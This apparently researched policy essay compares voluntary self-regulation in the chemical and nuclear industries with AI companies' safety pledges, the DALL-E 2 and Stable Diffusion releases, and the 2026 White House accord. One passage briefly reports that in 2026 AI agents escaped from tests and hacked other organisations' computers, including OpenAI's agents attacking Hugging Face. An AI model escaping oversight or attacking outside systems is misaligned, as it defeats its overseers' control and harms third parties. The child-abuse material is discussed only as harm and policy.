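King and Lenox found no sign that members cleaned up faster than non-members. In their main comparison, members improved more slowly. But when they compared each firm with its own record over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That second test depends on the few firms that joined or left partway through, so an effect in either direction would have been hard to detect. The safest reading is that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, and King and Lenox advise caution about the claim that it slowed them down.

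The industry as a whole did much better, with toxicity-weighted emissions falling by nearly half over the period. In one of the paper's estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by shifting campaigners' and neighbours' attention to firms that hadn't joined. Members may also have used up their cheap improvements earlier, and the comparison covers only three years before the programme began.

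These figures count against using Responsible Care as an example of undercutting. If non-members had been winning business by skipping precautions, their emissions would probably have fallen more slowly than members' emissions. But the study has no data on prices or sales, so some non-members may have undercut their rivals without it being visible in the average emissions.

A harder problem is that firms choose whether to join. If firms with stubborn pollution problems join in the hope of learning from others, they will look worse than non-members even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to get around this by finding reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring.

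*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's work, gives an example. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow will find it cheaper to meet the programme's requirements and may be more likely to join. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for a reason that shouldn't directly affect emissions in Louisiana. The researchers could estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing many such plants with plants owned by non-members.

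A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of average progress. Members' plants may still have been getting cleaner, but later than they would have without joining.

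The exact figure is less certain than the direction. The earlier version, which used a somewhat different sample and measured pollution relative to the number of employees, found no reliable difference on average, and an increase of 7 to 9% in air pollution only in some of its calculations. The New Jersey example also has a weakness, because if Dow paid for the work there by cutting its environmental budget in Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise whether or not Dow joined the programme. The method also can't cover firms that own only one plant, so for their full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied on other predictors of joining, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. None of this work suggests that the programme made the average member cleaner.

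The programme may still have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar methods on 2,963 plants, and later researchers count it among the papers that found an improvement in members' performance. This would make sense if companies put more effort into the parts of a pledge that also protect themselves. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its staff, while most of the harm from a steady release of toxic chemicals falls on other people.

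### Expulsion and certification

If a lack of penalties was the problem, programmes with penalties should attract better members. Lenox reports that he and Nash compared four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

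That is a sensible pattern, but four programmes can't establish it, especially since they differed in other ways too. Nash explains that the textile code was optional even for members of the association, and that only about a third of them took part. Many participants supplied brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. A textile firm with demanding customers has a reason to join that an ordinary chemical firm lacks, whether or not the programme ever expels members.

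The threat of expelling a firm and taking away its badge also works only on firms that have joined. American competition law limits what companies can do to a rival that stays outside, because a boycott meant to protect the environment can look very much like one meant to protect profits.

The chemical association gradually became stricter. At first only a consultant knew how individual members were doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the codes into practice, and began reporting the names of slow companies to one of its committees. Some of those companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. When the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, covered Lenox's research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced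 the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with mandatory outside checks. Third-party certification of the whole programme became compulsory in 2005.

Despite free riders, the association tightened its written rules, a change the trade magazine Chemical Processing called "remarkable". In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited research by him and Lenox with helping the programme achieve its promise.

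The available measurements don't show that third-party certification improved members' performance. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit.

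One possible explanation is that the certifiers were checking the wrong thing. Under an optional scheme the association introduced in 1994, outside reviewers checked that a company had a written plan for chemical spills in transit, but not whether the plan would work. If the compulsory version had the same weakness, a company could pass its audit without reducing its emissions.

### Why nuclear operators had to listen

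King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They cite Joseph Rees, who credits the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute's inspection teams include staff from other utilities, so the people judging a plant know how to run one and have their own reasons to worry about another utility's mistakes.

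A utility that ignores the institute also risks more than embarrassment before its peers, because two outside bodies can penalise it. The utilities' mutual insurer requires membership in the institute and considers its ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

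Nuclear operators had less to fear from undercutting. There were few of them, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a careful utility was unlikely to lose customers to a careless one. Operators also needed a federal licence to run a reactor. These advantages make it hard to say how much of the improvement the institute produced, especially as the government also paid closer attention to nuclear safety after Three Mile Island.

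Insurance might be the easiest part of this arrangement for other industries to copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways an insurer can make a client more careful: inspect its work, charge more for bad risks, or refuse cover if it won't follow a safety code. But insurance can also encourage carelessness, because someone else pays for part of the damage, and insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business or make only superficial checks. Trout thinks insurers could do some good in AI if a law required the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual that they owned together. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks but says it didn't fund the research.

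### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most of the AI companies with safety frameworks are well known, and several make the most capable models, much as the early members of Responsible Care were large firms in the more hazardous branches of chemistry. A framework could also make an AI company look responsible before it had done much, as the codes did for polluting chemical firms. The chemical evidence is therefore a reason to check the companies that sign voluntary commitments as well as those that don't.

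AI companies may find it easier than chemical companies to build individual reputations. Millions of people use ChatGPT or Claude directly and know who makes them, while few people could name the manufacturer of an industrial solvent. By Nash's reasoning, this should make a joint code less necessary. But Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would still damage the whole industry's reputation.

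AI companies are much harder to check than chemical companies. King and Lenox could compare signatories with non-signatories because the law required both groups to report their emissions in the same form. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no yearly register of the crimes each AI model has assisted, and researchers can't compare the harmfulness of different companies' misuse as they can compare that of arsenic and alcohol. A finding that signatories did no better than non-signatories could take many years to emerge, if it emerged at all.

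AI developers outside a voluntary scheme may also be harder to pressure than chemical firms were. The non-members in the chemical studies ran plants in the United States, where they were subject to environmental law and had neighbours who could complain. If King and Lenox are right that public attention helped to clean up these firms, it did so because Americans could put pressure on them. An AI developer in another country may sell to the same customers as Anthropic or OpenAI but answer to different officials and a different press. American campaigners could still persuade some of its customers to leave, but they would have much less influence over its permits, staff and local reputation.

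A regulator can order a leaking factory to stop, but it can't recall the copies of an open-weight model. Everyone knew whose plant had leaked at Bhopal, but if someone used a modified open-weight model on a private computer to plan an attack, investigators might never learn which model it was. The developer would then escape blame, and the public might turn against AI companies in general. Careful companies would have an even stronger reason to protect their shared reputation than chemical firms had after Bhopal, but they wouldn't know which developer to expel, sue or shame.

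The nuclear operators' solution has the same problem. It relied on a regulator that could close any plant in the country and an insurer that every operator needed. A mutual insurer like the one Trout proposes could pressure the few large developers that bought its policies, but a small foreign developer that gave away its weights would not need one.

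## Stable Diffusion and the restrictions on DALL-E 2

In August 2022 Stability AI, a start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI had a similar model, DALL-E 2, but kept it on its own servers, admitted users gradually and limited what they could make. Over the next five weeks or so, OpenAI began accepting uploaded photographs of real faces and then abolished its waiting list. Some journalists saw this as a cautious company losing ground to less cautious ones.

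The first safety framework was still a year away, so the limits on DALL-E 2 were product rules that OpenAI could change at any time. But they kept willing customers out, so the episode is an early test of whether a rival's open release can lead a careful company to loosen its restrictions.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI first showed DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring of 2022. Realistic faces worried the company from the start, partly because people could use them to deceive and partly because the model reproduced stereotypes. When users asked for photographs of chief executives, nearly all the results were white men. According to *Hello, ChatGPT*, a chapter of Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy*, OpenAI barred an internal group of 400 testers from publicly sharing realistic portraits.

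On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations of its rules, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 images downloaded or shared. But early users knew that OpenAI was watching them and could close their accounts, so the figure is a poor guide to what the general public would do.

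OpenAI first relaxed its restrictions on faces on 21 June, two months before Stability AI's public release. It told testers they could share realistic faces of people who didn't exist. Vice reported that OpenAI credited two new safety measures in its email, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) added that OpenAI believed it could now block attempts to depict public figures.

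On 20 July OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people from the waiting list over the coming weeks. Users could now sell the images they made and buy about 460 more for $15 when their free allowance ran out. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) also listed the remaining restrictions. The company rejected uploads containing realistic faces, blocked likenesses of public figures, and prohibited violent, adult and political images. It had also removed the most explicit pictures from the model's training data.

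Olson describes a side effect of that last precaution. When OpenAI's researchers tried to remove sexualised images of women, they found that this reduced the number of women in the data "by quite a lot", in the words of Mira Murati, then the company's head of research and product. They had to adjust the filtering to avoid damaging the model.

### Stability AI's open release

Researchers at Runway, which makes video and image tools, and at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich led the development of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI supplied the computing power and gave the model to just over a thousand researchers in the second week of August. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against public figures and highly toxic content.

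The public release followed on 22 August. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that one crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home, without joining a waiting list or sending requests to a company that might refuse them.

Stability AI took some precautions. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a safety classifier that was on by default. However, users could readily adjust the classifier. The company presented it as a way to remove images that users might not want, whereas OpenAI's filters also blocked images that users were trying to make.

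The company called this a "safe and ethical release" and said it had worked on it with legal, ethics and technical staff at Hugging Face. It invited the public to help improve the classifier, and argued that the technology could transform how people communicate. PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) reported that its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told followers the model was the first of a series that would "activate the creative potential of humanity". On this view, people should decide for themselves what to create and answer for what they do with it. The argument is stronger for harms to the person using the model than for harms to others, such as someone whose face a stranger puts into a pornographic picture.

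### OpenAI's changes in September

On 19 September, four weeks after the public release of Stable Diffusion, OpenAI told users that they could upload and edit pictures of real faces. It had offered this feature in an earlier version but withdrew it for safety reasons, according to The Decoder. Users still weren't allowed to upload pictures of other people without those people's consent, although OpenAI had no practical way to check.

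Nine days later the company removed the waiting list. OpenAI attributed the change to better safety systems in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). It said it had learned from how people used the model, made its filters harder to get around and developed new ways to detect misuse. On 3 November it let outside developers build DALL-E into their own products.

OpenAI had widened access to DALL-E 2 and restored a popular feature, but it kept some of its most restrictive rules, and the model remained less permissive than Stable Diffusion. OpenAI still prohibited images of celebrities and politicians, and its filters still blocked sexual, violent and political content.

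### Did Stability AI cause the relaxation?

The press offered the competitive explanation almost immediately. The Verge's *OpenAI’s image generator DALL-E can now edit human faces* described OpenAI as "outflanked" by rivals that placed fewer restraints on users. The Washington Post (2022) wrote that "upstarts" had eroded OpenAI's ability to lead by example. These were journalists' interpretations of the market and don't establish why OpenAI's managers chose those dates.

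A commercial motive is still plausible. OpenAI had started charging in July, so anyone still on the waiting list was a potential customer it was turning away. After 22 August, that person could download a free alternative. Gizmodo (2022) reported that OpenAI's letter about faces also mentioned demand from users, including filmmakers and a surgeon who wanted to help patients visualise results. People may complain more about a missing feature when a competitor offers it, so customer demand and competition are hard to separate.

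But OpenAI had been loosening its restrictions since May. It had gone from 200 users to adding 1,000 a week, and had then invited a million people. It had also relaxed one rule on faces and allowed commercial use. By the time it removed the waiting list, more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E, and open registration was the obvious next step even without Stable Diffusion.

The public release on 22 August can't have caused the changes in May, June and July, but it could have brought the September changes forward. Earlier competition could also have influenced the summer changes, since Google and Meta had revealed similar systems, which they were holding back, and Midjourney, another start-up, had opened its generator to the public.

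OpenAI's stated reason is equally hard to test. The company had given much the same explanation in June, before Stability AI's release, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't invent it to hide a response to competition. But the explanation may just have been the company's usual way of announcing wider access. OpenAI had published figures on violations in May, but its September announcement of open registration included no measurements of how much the filters had improved.

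Olson's account suggests another explanation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had long advised start-ups to release products early and learn from their users, and he wanted as many people as possible to try DALL-E 2. Some employees already thought the company was moving too fast. If Altman saw the restrictions as temporary from the start, OpenAI would have dropped them once the early stages went well, even without a rival.

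There is also little sign that OpenAI was losing business. Between 28 September and 3 November, DALL-E grew from 1.5 million users to more than 3 million, and from 2 million images a day to 4 million. These figures date from after OpenAI relaxed its restrictions, so they can't show how many people would have left if the waiting list had stayed. But they make it hard to argue that free downloads had taken most of OpenAI's market.

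Stability AI may therefore have hastened changes that OpenAI was already making, but the dates alone can't prove this. Strong evidence against the competitive explanation would be an OpenAI schedule from July that already planned open registration for September, while a message from late August moving the launch to an earlier date because of Stable Diffusion would strongly support it.

Stable Diffusion could have given OpenAI a less commercial reason to relax its restrictions, because the restrictions now prevented less harm. The Verge reported in September that people were already using Stable Diffusion to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. People whom OpenAI refused could now make such pictures at home. OpenAI didn't offer this argument in its announcements.

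### Child abuse images and a model that nobody could withdraw

The best evidence of serious harm concerns a later version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway released in October 2022. OpenAI had already ended its waiting list by then, so this version did not influence that decision.

In June 2023 Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make abuse images. Some trained the model further on pictures of real victims to produce new images of the same children, and others sexualised ordinary photographs. Realistic fakes also make it harder for investigators to find children who are being abused now.

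Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that in a sample of online communities devoted to child abuse, photorealistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files that members shared in June 2023, and a later analysis put them at around 1%. However, the proportion of AI-generated images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% to 82.8%. These percentages describe only the communities Thorn sampled, and the number of photorealistic AI-generated images could have grown while their share stayed stable if members were sharing more abuse files overall.

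Later in 2023 the Stanford group examined LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and captions. Stable Diffusion had been trained on parts of it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how the researchers searched without viewing the material, using software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known child sexual abuse images, along with other automated methods. They found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

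That is fewer than one suspected image per million entries. Researchers had previously thought that image generators produced abuse material by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent pictures of children (Fortune, 2023). Thiel's report didn't reject that explanation, and warned that the abuse images probably influenced the model somewhat but didn't necessarily add much to its ability to combine the two subjects. Removing every illegal image from the training data might therefore have left much of the problem in place. Removing most of the adult pornography as well, as OpenAI had tried to do, would have been a more promising precaution, and downloading the weights couldn't undo it.

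LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it offline when it learned of the findings. It published a cleaned version in August 2024, after deleting more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images. This helped people who wanted to train new models, but it didn't change Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images.

At the end of that month, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, 22 months after releasing it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. His question may have prompted the decision, but Runway didn't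 say so.

The removal didn't affect existing copies. In November 2024 Thorn still described Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular base model among these offenders, and in December 2025 Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that it "still circulates widely".

Runway's release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 seems to have added a real danger, since the model stayed popular even after newer image generators appeared. Offenders might have turned to another model if Runway had never released it, and Thorn acknowledges that other models may be able to produce abuse images. But Thorn considers Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk because of its training data.

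### The child-safety pledge and the law

In April 2024 ten companies accepted a set of child-safety principles that two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, had drawn up. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined later. The initiative aims to make models less able to produce abuse material, improve detection of such images and limit the spread of tools that offenders use.

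Several of the signatories publish open weights. One of them, Mistral AI, promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit the following month and still hadn't published one at the end of 2025. Companies with little else in common may agree to act against child abuse material because it is illegal and almost no customer would defend it. The eleven companies Thorn names don't include Runway or Hugging Face. Hugging Face helped write the paper setting out the principles, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on its site for about four months after the pledge began.

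Thorn publishes reports on what the signatories have done and is working with standards bodies in the hope that outside auditors will eventually check them.

Thorn notes that AI-generated child abuse material is illegal, just as photographs of abuse are. American prosecutors have charged people with making it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave online platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim can get an image taken down this way, but the person who made it may still have the model and be able to make another.

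## Government-brokered pledges from 2023 to 2026

Two non-profits drew up the child-safety principles, but governments arranged companies' three broader pledges about dangerous AI models, none of which carries a penalty. The White House brokered the first in 2023, the British and South Korean governments brokered the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House brokered the third on 29 September 2026.

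| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, mostly American | 20 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia | 6 companies, all American |
| Main promise | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | Publish a safety framework | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Means of checking | None | Outsiders can read the frameworks | An outside auditor for each company |
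| Notable developers that didn't sign | Midjourney, Runway, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Midjourney, Stability AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Mistral AI, Stability AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI |

Governments decide which companies to approach, so a company missing from a list of signatories may never have been invited. Mistral AI, a French developer of open-weight models, was only a few months old when the first pledge appeared.

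### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

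The companies promised to test their models for dangers, with outside help, and to tell each other and governments what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward people who reported flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The remaining commitments covered public reporting, research on harm to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

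The White House changed the scope of the pledge between the two rounds. The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and DALL-E 2. A company that kept releasing models less powerful than the leading ones could have signed without taking on any obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it applied to less advanced developers such as Cohere and Stability AI. It still didn't cover models already released, such as Stable Diffusion.

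Michigan Public (2023) reported that the White House had no exact outline for holding companies to their pledge. The pledge was supposed to last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

### What the signatories could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each in the pledge's own words. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the item described, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores,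 and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. With eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can't be higher than 21%, so 17% is more believable.

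This doesn't mean that the weights were easy to steal, since companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points. Meta and Stability AI, which publish the weights of many of their models, both scored zero. The commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, so a company could protect a model's weights until release and then let anyone download them without breaking its promise.

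### Why the later signatories scored lower

Company size explains only part of the gap. Among the companies that joined in September, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored between 50% and 53%, while Cohere scored 43% and Scale AI and Stability AI scored 37%, a difference of only two to five points out of 30. Apple had the lowest score of all, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a small fraction of Apple's staff, had the highest.

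Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, predicts the scores much better. Each of the six members outscored all ten other companies, and the members averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, the same as Stability AI. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which probably left few people to work on its White House pledge.

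Forum members had an advantage because the forum publishes technical reports that help companies keep such commitments. The pledge also suited their business, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why the first group did better. Protecting weights, for instance, matters less to a company that mostly uses other developers' models.

The scoring sometimes favoured companies that a commitment didn't apply to. Eight signatories made no sound or image models, yet each received all four points for marking AI-made content. Those four points are 13% of the points available, the same as Apple's entire score. Stability AI made image generators, so it had to earn these points, and it didn't get all of them.

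Smaller firms may also do more than they disclose. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a firm could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. Large companies employ people to write safety reports, but a start-up's engineers may restrict access to its weights and never write about it. The study can't show whether a company that reported no safety work did any.

However, some of the promised work is hard to do in secret. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, and eight companies scored zero on this commitment. Poor disclosure therefore probably doesn't explain all the low scores, but finding out how much it explains would require an inspection.

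The bigger gap in the evidence is that Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only on one date. King and Lenox compared chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care over several years. Without a similar comparison, nobody can tell whether the White House pledge made OpenAI more careful or whether OpenAI would have scored 83% anyway. The scores also don't show whether Midjourney or Mistral AI gained customers by not signing.

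### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. This promise was more specific than most in the White House pledge, and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates made it alongside American companies.

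By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR listed six others as having published nothing, and all of those except Inflection have released open-weight models.

Openness alone doesn't explain this pattern, because Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have also published weights and all five have frameworks. Size doesn't fully explain it either, since Magic, a small start-up, has a framework, while Samsung, a very large company, had published only something narrower. It may also have mattered that the five open-weight developers had less capable models than the leading American companies, and that most faced less pressure from American customers and officials.

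Whatever the reason, a company that signed in Seoul and then published nothing got good publicity without doing the work. This free-riding can't be seen from a list of signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so they did not free-ride in this way.

The frameworks that did appear vary a good deal. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 18%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Other AI companies had already written much of what the low-scoring frameworks lacked, so the low scores don't come only from holding a young industry to the standards of aviation and nuclear power.

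The frameworks differed most in how companies oversee their own decisions. A framework combining the best existing practices would score 75% in this area, but the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies got no marks for internal audit, meaning checks by staff independent of the people being checked. All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Most frameworks define thresholds with words such as "severe", which leave a company free to decide after the fact whether it has crossed one.

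A small company has less excuse for a low score on the Seoul commitments than on the White House pledge, because the Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework. Even so, a company's actual practices may be better or worse than its framework suggests.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry. This weakness matters more for undercutting because a developer that never signed a pledge could weaken the standards for companies that did by releasing a dangerous model first.

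### The White House accord of September 2026

The third pledge followed a summer in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the pledge, a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

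Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out the four layers that each company should have:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team with the authority to check that those controls work and to get problems fixed.
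3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits based on very different tests.

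Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the two earlier pledges and have safety frameworks, so not signing is poor evidence that a company is careless about safety. No foreign company signed, so the accord doesn't cover Mistral AI, Cohere or any Chinese developer of open-weight models.

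The four layers fit closed models better than open ones, because a company can't monitor a model that people have downloaded. None of the layers specifically covers when to publish weights or how to protect them, and protecting weights was the commitment on which companies scored worst in 2023. Five of the six signatories have released open-weight models, so the omission matters for them as much as for the companies that didn't sign.

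Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. If so, signing added little to their expenses, and a rival saved little by staying out, because a firm can undercut signatories only by avoiding a burden they bear. The outside audit is probably the most likely source of new expense, but companies can decide how thorough it should be.

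In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) wrote that the accord went further than the 2023 pledge by placing outside experts inside the companies, with the power to raise the alarm. The third layer doesn't require experts to be embedded, since a yearly visit from an auditor could satisfy it. Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised embedded evaluators earlier in September, but separately from the accord.

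Other critics focused on the wording. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin compared the accord with the agreements he used to negotiate for the government committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin noted that they use "will" only for their meetings about standards. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert, who objected that nobody had defined terms such as "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them.

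Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequence for a company that ignored it.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

A pledge without penalties may still have legal force, because American law forbids companies to deceive their customers. To punish a broken pledge on those grounds, the Federal Trade Commission would have to show that the company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices.

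Suppose a bank chooses a developer's model because the developer advertises that an independent auditor has tested its filters. If no auditor ever saw the filters, the commission would have a fairly strong case. Its case would be much weaker against a developer that had only signed a document saying that companies "should" hire auditors, because that statement is closer to an opinion than a claim about the product.

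The older promises are easier to check. A safety framework may specify which tests a company runs and what it does with the results, so an investigator can compare the text with the company's records. Vague parts of a framework are harder to check, so a company can break them with less risk. Even in California, where a developer can be fined for violating its own framework, Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

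The commission also has limited powers. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it seeks an order that it can enforce with fines later. But according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the commission disclosed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others the day after the accord, into what they had told the public and how they had contained their agents. The blog doesn't describe this as a case about broken pledges, though the investigation raises some of the same questions.

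AI Central reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also described the large companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. He may be keen to punish a company for false safety claims, but he seems less likely to want more companies to make safety claims at all.

Deception law is of limited use against undercutting because it applies only to companies that have promised something. A developer that never mentions safety gives investigators nothing to compare with its conduct, and one based abroad with no American customers is even harder to reach. Stricter enforcement would make signatories more honest, but it would also give careless companies another reason not to sign.

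### Whether pledges lead to laws

Supporters of pledges don't usually claim that signing one is enough. The White House called the 2023 commitments an "important bridge to government action". Companies can try different methods under a pledge before legislators choose one, and countries with different legal systems can agree on the same broad promises. If one company publishes its thresholds or hires an outside evaluator, others find it harder to argue that doing so is impossible.

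The history of safety frameworks supports that defence. Anthropic wrote one voluntarily in 2023, the Seoul signatories promised to do the same, and California and the European Union then wrote frameworks into law. Legislators didn't have to invent a format, because a dozen companies had already produced examples. But the companies might have published them without the Seoul pledge, and legislators could have copied Anthropic's.

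A government can also reverse the move from voluntary pledges to regulation. President Biden followed the 2023 pledge with an executive order, which Trump rescinded. Ben Buchanan, who helped write that pledge, told Sanger that its drafters had always known promises alone wouldn't be enough. In 2026 the signatories said only that "over time, it may make sense" to put their four layers into law. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry quoted in Nautilus, summarised their real message as "We agree not to be regulated". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

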